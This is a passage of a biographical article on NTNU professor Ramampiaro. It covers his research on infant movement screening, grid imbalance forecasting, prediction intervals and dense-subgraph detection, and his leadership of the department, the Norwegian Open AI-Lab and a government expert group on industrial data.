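Part of the chain is now in clinical use. St Olavs asks families whose infants have been in its neonatal intensive care unit to film them at home before the three-month check-up. The group had found that home videos were as useful as hospital ones.

In January 2026, Norwegian SciTech News reported that attempts to license the method behind the prediction software to an established company had failed, and that Adde's start-up, In-Motion Technologies, had two employees and was looking for investors. Regulators treat such software as a medical device and want to know how it reaches its decisions. Adde and colleagues have only begun to work this out.

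A search found no newer validation study by the group. One would be useful because the 2022 videos came from a fixed camera above a standard mattress, and the program's accuracy may differ on home recordings. Spittle, Marschik and colleagues, including Adde, set out five steps towards automated assessment in *Towards universal early screening for cerebral palsy* (2025). The steps begin with software validation standards and large, diverse data sets, and end with regulation and introduction into clinics.

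### Forecasting imbalances in the power grid

Electricity production has to match consumption at every moment, or the grid's frequency drifts from 50 hertz. When Salem, Helge Langseth and Ramampiaro studied this problem, the Nordic market planned production only hour by hour. Statnett, which operates Norway's transmission grid, had to correct any imbalance that arose within each hour. It could ask large producers to adjust their output, but this took up to 15 minutes, and the faster automatic reserves were scarce and expensive. A good forecast of imbalances would let the operators act early.

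In *Forecasting Intra-Hour Imbalances in Electric Power Systems*, Salem, Kathuria and colleagues (2019) used 120 separate models to predict the imbalance for every five minutes of the next two hours in each of Norway's five price areas. Each model received the current imbalance, the imbalances of the past two hours, and time information such as the hour, holidays and the height of the sun.

The models were quantile regression forests, which consist of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past situations into groups by their input values. The forecast is a weighted average of the imbalances that followed the past situations that the trees group with the present one. The spread of those imbalances gives a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, here 95 per cent.

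The researchers trained the models on 12 months of data, tested them on the next month, and repeated this through 2016. In the NO1 area, the average error grew from 12 megawatts five minutes ahead to 40 megawatts 65 minutes ahead. Over the same horizons, the intervals contained the true value between 93.2 and 96.7 per cent of the time, depending on the area.

The forecasts also beat an approximation of Statnett's own planning tool, even though the approximation used actual consumption, which nobody knows beforehand. This comparison covered only the first 35 minutes and the months from March to September. The new models did not use production plans, so they could not predict a rare imbalance that the plans would have revealed. For that reason, Salem and colleagues intended the models to supplement Statnett's tool. They were building a prototype for the control room, but the paper has no results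 from operators using it.

### Making intervals narrow and reliable

The 2019 paper reports how often the forecast intervals contained the true value, but not their average width. Without the width, readers can't tell how useful the rate is, because an interval that contains the true value 95 per cent of the time may still be too wide to use. A forecast that the imbalance will be between −5,000 and 5,000 megawatts is easy to get right, but an operator can't act on it. A range of two megawatts would be very informative if it contained the true value often enough.

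Salem, Langseth and Ramampiaro (2020), in *Prediction Intervals*, trained neural networks to produce intervals with both qualities, along with a single best estimate. Training adjusts a network to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

*L* = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) · *W* + λ₁(1 − λ₂) · *C* + λ₂ · *E* + ξ · *P*

- *W* is the average width of the intervals that contain the true value.
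- *C* = max(0, 0.95 − coverage)² is the penalty for unreliability, where coverage is the share of true values inside their intervals. It is zero once coverage reaches 95 per cent.
- *E* is the average squared error of the best estimate.
- *P* is a penalty for best estimates that fall outside their own interval.

The researchers choose λ₁, λ₂ and ξ, which set how much each part matters. On one data set, λ₁ = 0.975 and λ₂ = 0.05 worked well. With those values, and leaving out *E* and *P*, three invented sets of intervals would score as follows:

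| Average width | Coverage | Width part | Coverage part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 95% | 0.0238 | 0 | 0.0238 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.0190 | 0.0023 | 0.0213 |
| 0.8 | 85% | 0.0190 | 0.0093 | 0.0283 |

Narrowing the intervals is worthwhile if coverage drops to 90 per cent but not if it drops to 85. The 95 per cent target is therefore not strictly enforced, and the researchers have to check the coverage themselves when they choose the settings.

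They trained five networks for each task. They drew a bell curve from each network's interval and best estimate, allowing one side to be wider than the other. They then averaged the five curves and cut off 2.5 per cent at each end to get the final interval. This interval is wider when the networks' predictions differ, because the averaged curve spreads out.

On ten public data sets, coverage was between 94 and 100 per cent. On seven of them, the new method gave narrower intervals than the method it built on, by Tim Pearce and others. Training was also far more reliable, as Pearce's method needed 147 repeated attempts to produce 830 networks and the new method needed none.

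The researchers tuned their own method by hand on five data sets, including four of the seven where it did best, which weakens the comparison of interval widths. On three sets, a simpler method that predicts a bell curve gave narrower intervals with sufficient coverage. Salem and colleagues also didn't test the new networks on Statnett's data, so the paper doesn't show that the networks would improve the 2019 forecasts. Van Gompel, Claessens and Develder later used groups of neural networks to forecast grid imbalance in *Probabilistic forecasting of power system imbalance using neural network-based ensembles* (2024).

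In 2022, Ramampiaro and Langseth also studied manipulation of electricity markets and, with S. Tiwari and G. Bell, published a survey of machine learning for financial market surveillance.

### Finding dense parts of networks and tables

Duong, Ramampiaro and Kjetil Nørvåg worked on quickly finding small groups of nodes with unusually heavy connections in a network. In a network of users and servers, such a group may be a sign of an attack, with a few users sending a huge number of requests to a few servers on the same day. An exact method exists for simple networks, but its running time can grow with the sixth power of the number of nodes, so doubling the number of nodes could make the search take 64 times as long.

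In the simplest case, the density of a group of nodes is the total weight of the connections inside it divided by the number of nodes. Suppose four accounts, A, B, C and D, have exchanged payments: five between A and B, four between A and C, three between B and C, and one between C and D. The usual fast method repeatedly removes the node with the least connection weight and remembers the densest group it has seen:

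1. All four accounts share 13 payments, so the density is 13/4 = 3.25.
2. D has the fewest payments, one, so the method removes it. A, B and C share 12 payments, which gives a density of 12/3 = 4.
3. C now has seven payments, B eight and A nine. The method removes C, and the density falls to 5/2 = 2.5.
4. Removing B leaves A alone, with a density of 0.

The method returns A, B and C, which really is the densest group here. In general it may miss the densest group, but earlier researchers had proved that its answer always has at least half the highest density. Duong, Ramampiaro and colleagues (2021), in *Density Guarantee on Finding Multiple Subgraphs and Subtensors*, raised this guarantee to

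½ · (1 + 1/min(*y*, √*n*)) × the highest density,

where *n* is the number of nodes in the network and *y* the number in the densest group. For the four accounts, *y* = 3 and √*n* = 2, so the guarantee is 75 per cent of the highest density, or 3.

The proof considers the nodes that remain just before the method first removes a member of the densest group. These nodes still include the whole group. If the group makes up a large share of the network, there can't be many other nodes left to dilute it. If the group is small, a second argument, based on how little weight each removal can take away, gives a better bound. Together, the two arguments cover groups of every size.

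The gain shrinks as networks grow. In a network of a million nodes, a densest group of ten raises the guarantee from 50 to 55 per cent, but a group of 1,000 or more raises it only to 50.05 per cent. The improvement is therefore mostly theoretical for the very large data sets that require a fast method, unless the densest group is tiny.

The work began with tensors, which are tables that can have more than two dimensions, such as visits by user, web page and date. The density of any part of the table is the sum of its entries divided by its number of slices, where a slice is a single user, page or date. For a table with three dimensions, older methods were guaranteed to find a part with at least a third of the highest density. In one of the paper's examples, where the table has eight slices and its densest part has five, the new guarantee is about 57 per cent of that density.

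*Multiple Dense Subtensor Estimation with High Density Guarantee* (2020), by Duong, Ramampiaro and Nørvåg, had already addressed another weakness of most methods, which found only one dense part at a time. The 2021 paper proves that a sufficiently large table with three dimensions has at least seven parts with a third or more of the highest density. But the parts counted in the proof are nested and differ by a few slices, so they needn't be seven separate attacks. Duong and colleagues report that their program was up to 6.9 times faster than the leading alternatives and found parts up to two million times denser. The largest gain in density is far beyond what the proof guarantees.

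## Leadership of the department and AI lab, and work for the government

NTNU lists nine publications by Ramampiaro from 2018, four from 2022 and one from 2024. By 2024 he was running the Department of Computer Science (IDI) and the Norwegian Open AI-Lab.

### The Norwegian Open AI-Lab

Ramampiaro became director of the lab in 2022. The lab celebrated its fifth anniversary that autumn, according to NTNU's *News*, so it dates from about 2017. Telenor and NTNU seem to have founded it together, since IDI's strategy in NTNU's *About us* lists a "Telenor-NTNU AI lab" as an example of long-term cooperation with industry. Trym Holter was an earlier director.

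The lab serves mainly as a hub, connecting AI researchers from several NTNU departments with partners such as Telenor, the bank DNB and the Norwegian Public Roads Administration. Partners propose topics for master's theses, and the lab awards prizes for the best theses each year. It also supports the Nordic Probabilistic AI School, a summer school on machine learning that deals explicitly with uncertainty. In 2023 the school had about 700 applicants for 160 places.

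NorwAI, the Norwegian Research Center for AI Innovation, is separate from the lab, though it is also at NTNU and shares some of the lab's researchers and events. It has public and private funding, and its director is Jon Atle Gulla, Ramampiaro's co-author on the news summaries. In the Telenor announcement *New Norwegian AI centre ready to shape the future*, Martinkenaite described NorwAI as a complement to the lab with a strong focus on applied research and innovation. Ramampiaro's department hosts NorwAI, but he directed only the lab.

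By 2023 the lab had 17 partnerships, and its affiliated staff were working on 48 research projects, 13 more than the year before, according to the Research Council of Norway's *Evaluation of Mathematics, ICT and Technology 2023-2024* (2024). The evaluation committee praised the lab for turning scattered activities into a recognisable brand, but it also treated all AI research at NTNU as the lab's foundation. A project could count towards the 48 because someone on it was affiliated with the lab, so the figure doesn't show how many projects the lab started or funded.

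Two agreements from 2024 are easier to attribute to it. The regional bank SpareBank 1 SMN promised 40 million kroner over five years for research on responsible AI, work against financial crime, and training for businesses in central Norway. Ramampiaro also signed a contract with Trondheim municipality to study new ways of collecting health data for AI research, including how to use Helseplattformen, the region's shared patient record system.

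He was also the lab's contact for DeepInMotion, a project funded by the Research Council that continues the research on predicting cerebral palsy from videos of infants. It aims to build a smartphone service and to give medical staff explanations of the program's predictions, which the 2022 study could not provide.

Much of the director's documented work was explaining AI to visitors. In June 2023 he told the prime minister about NorHEAD, a centre that uses machine learning to improve the treatment of headaches. That November he gave a presentation to Karianne Tung, the new minister of digitalisation, whose visit included discussions of regulation and keeping a human "in the loop". Between the two visits the government announced a billion kroner for AI research. Inga Strümke and John Krogstie, both from the lab's core team, joined the expert group that advised on how to spend it. There is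 no evidence that the visits influenced the decision.

Ramampiaro's personal homepage at NTNU still lists him as the lab's director, but the newer staff page lists this as a past position. NTNU's *People* page includes him in the lab's core team as a professor and head of department.

### Running a merged department

Ramampiaro once headed DART, one of the units that make up IDI. Unit leaders at IDI are responsible for both a subject area and the people who work in it.

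In 2016 NTNU merged with the university colleges of South Trøndelag and Gjøvik, and several of their computing groups joined IDI. The department became one of the largest at NTNU. The university lists about 260 department staff on one page (210 in Trondheim and 50 in Gjøvik) and over 300 on another. The department has 2,876 students of its own and also teaches programming to students from the rest of the university.

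After the merger, IDI formed six units. The smallest had about 25 people and the largest over 80, a lot for one leader who also has a research field to look after. After Deloitte's staff survey, the department started a reorganisation project, FRIDI ("Future IDI"), in October 2022. According to NTNU's *Organisational development*, the head of department gave the project group its mandate on 18 November. Representatives of the units, the employees and the safety service were to investigate Deloitte's findings further and propose measures for the management to decide on.

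The group's reports covered staff turnover, the marking of master's theses, administrative support and the lack of a common identity, among other things. The first one dealt with the unit leaders. It contains four measures for which Ramampiaro is named as responsible, and by late 2024 none of them was complete:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Set aside 80 to 100 per cent of a post for leading a unit | Not started |
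| Clarify the roles of unit leader and deputy | Under way |
| Develop a culture of good leadership | Under way |
| Write a plan for storing and sharing information | Not started |

By then, the deputy roles in the second row were no longer used in practice. The project group wanted to give deputies paid time for the role, but IDI concluded after talks with the university's top leadership that this wasn't feasible. It planned instead to give unit leaders more time or split the largest units. It has probably split at least one since, because NTNU now lists seven units, including separate ones for information systems and software engineering.

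The table doesn't fairly summarize how the project went. Unit leaders gained access to the payroll, accounting and personnel systems in 2023, and every unit got its own budget account in January 2024. The head of the technical staff joined the management group. NTNU names nobody as responsible for these completed measures, so Ramampiaro's part in them is unclear.

### The evaluation of 2024

The Research Council's evaluation appeared in December 2024. A committee of eight, chaired by the Swedish professor Rebecka Jörnsten, based it on the department's self-assessment, statistics and an hour-long video interview. Most of the evaluation's figures end in 2021 or 2022, so they mainly cover the years before Ramampiaro is known to have been in charge.

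The committee rated the research very good to excellent overall. Of the ten groups it assessed, two did outstanding research and one was only good. Between 2019 and 2021, 22 per cent of the department's publications were among the most-cited tenth, more than double the share expected of an average department. The share of publications with foreign co-authors rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 60 per cent in 2022.

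Publications grew from 226 to 362 a year over the same period. The committee said that staff numbers had grown faster, but its figures conflict. In one passage it puts full-time research staff at 86 in 2013 and 222 in 2021, and in another it says their number grew by 45 per cent. If the 45 per cent figure is right, publications per researcher rose.

The criticism of hiring is harder to dispute. From 2017 to 2022 the number of associate professors grew from 34 to 51, but the share of women among them fell to 13 per cent. Women made up 16 per cent of full professors. The committee called this a missed opportunity, since a department growing this quickly can change its gender balance without waiting for anyone to retire. It also noted that student numbers had grown faster than the teaching staff, and that nobody at IDI had won one of the European Research Council's (ERC) personal grants, which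 are awarded in open competition.

The committee considered the Applied Artificial Intelligence group comparable to similar groups abroad, but placed the Artificial Intelligence Foundations group slightly below them. Despite its name, the Foundations group published mostly on applications, such as hate speech classification. Both groups had few papers at the leading AI conferences.

It recommended, among other things, that IDI should:

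- keep hiring professors, so that teaching loads stay reasonable;
- train researchers to apply for ERC grants and give them time to do it;
- secure access to more graphics processors, the chips used for machine learning;
- decide how to open new research areas and close old ones;
- aim for at least 40 per cent of each sex;
- explain how its units, which manage people, relate to its research groups.

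The committee also thought that the deputy head for sustainability should either get real power over resources or lose the post, and it advised the department to check its spelling.

### The expert group on industrial data

Ramampiaro led the government's expert group on industrial data in 2021 and 2022. Stortinget, Norway's parliament, considered the government's data policy in its 2020–2021 session. The government gave as a reason for setting up the group that it becomes harder to settle who may see data, and who may build products on it, as more companies share it. For example, sensor readings from a factory's pump could be useful to the factory, the company that built the pump, the company that services it, and a fourth company that wants to predict breakdowns.

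An earlier expert group, on data sharing in business more generally, reported in 2020. According to the Norwegian Government's *Data as a resource in business and industry*, the group found that companies felt they had little room to act because they worried about breaking complicated rules. It wanted advisory bodies to help companies with the rules on competition, privacy and state aid. It also thought companies could protect most of their rights by combining good technical systems with standard contracts.

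Ramampiaro's group had a narrower subject, data sharing between companies. Pedersen and Nordahl (2025) quote its mandate in *Datadeling, konfidensialitet og datakvalitet*, a presentation from the risk management company DNV. The government asked the group for advice on legal, technical and commercial matters. For the pump, these would include who has a right to the readings, what format the companies exchange them in, and what the factory gets in return. The group was also to identify practices that help or hinder sharing, and to make existing knowledge usable for companies that wanted to start sharing data.

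The expert group delivered its report in May 2022. In February 2023, Sigbjørn Gjelsvik, the minister responsible for digitalisation in business, answered 18 proposals on data-driven industry from four members of parliament. Gjelsvik wrote in the letter, included in Stortinget's *Dok. 8:73 S (2022-2023) Representantforslag om datadrevet industri* (2023), that the ministry had signed a cooperation agreement with Digital Norway, partly to follow up the group's report. Digital Norway helps companies with digital skills and data sharing, and leads Nemonoor, a centre that advises small businesses and public bodies on using AI.

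The letter gives no results from the agreement. It reports that the national data catalogue grew from 1,206 data sets in July 2020 to 1,665 in February 2023, but Gjelsvik used this figure to describe the government's wider policy of making data available. The figure can't show whether more factories were sharing readings with their suppliers. In 2025 Pedersen and Nordahl still listed confidentiality, complex rules and the fear of making a mistake among the barriers to sharing. They advised bringing in lawyers and starting with low-risk data. The worry that companies expressed in 2020 therefore seems to have continued after both expert groups ended.

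### Current boards and public statements

Ramampiaro sits on the board of Informatics Europe, an association of university computer science departments and research institutes. The government has appointed him for 2024 to 2027 to the National Geodata Council, which advises on maps and other geographic data. He is also a member of the National Data Privacy Board, probably the body called Personvernnemnda in Norwegian, which hears appeals against decisions by the Norwegian Data Protection Authority. NTNU also lists him as a board member of W Initiative but does not describe the organisation.

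His public comments on AI became frequent in 2023, after ChatGPT made the subject popular. That May, the newspaper Dagens Næringsliv interviewed him for an article about Harvey, an AI system for lawyers, and the lab described his attitude as careful optimism. In July he said on Sky News that AI might change future jobs but that human competence would always be needed. The lab's summaries of these comments do not include his reasons.

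Ramampiaro (2024) went into more detail in a talk for Informatics Europe, *AI in education and research in the LLM era*. He described Norway as a society built on trust, with great confidence in government and technology, and asked how schools and universities could use AI without losing that trust. He pointed to teachers whose knowledge lags behind the technology, cheating in exams and insecure students. He also said NTNU was working with the Data Protection Authority and Microsoft to assess whether the public sector was ready for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

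In the same talk he compared three ways of using AI. Ready-made systems are cheap and easy to use, but they give no lasting advantage, presumably because competitors can buy them too. Training a model from scratch is expensive and often takes large amounts of data and a team of specialists. The third way is to combine a model that somebody else has trained with one's own data. This costs less and puts AI within reach of small organisations, though he gave no figures.

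Ramampiaro argued that Norway needs its own language models. They could reflect Norwegian culture, values and regulations, be transparent, respect intellectual property and be adapted to particular fields. He did not claim they would perform better, and NorwAI's model had the lowest scores in the PersonalSum tests.
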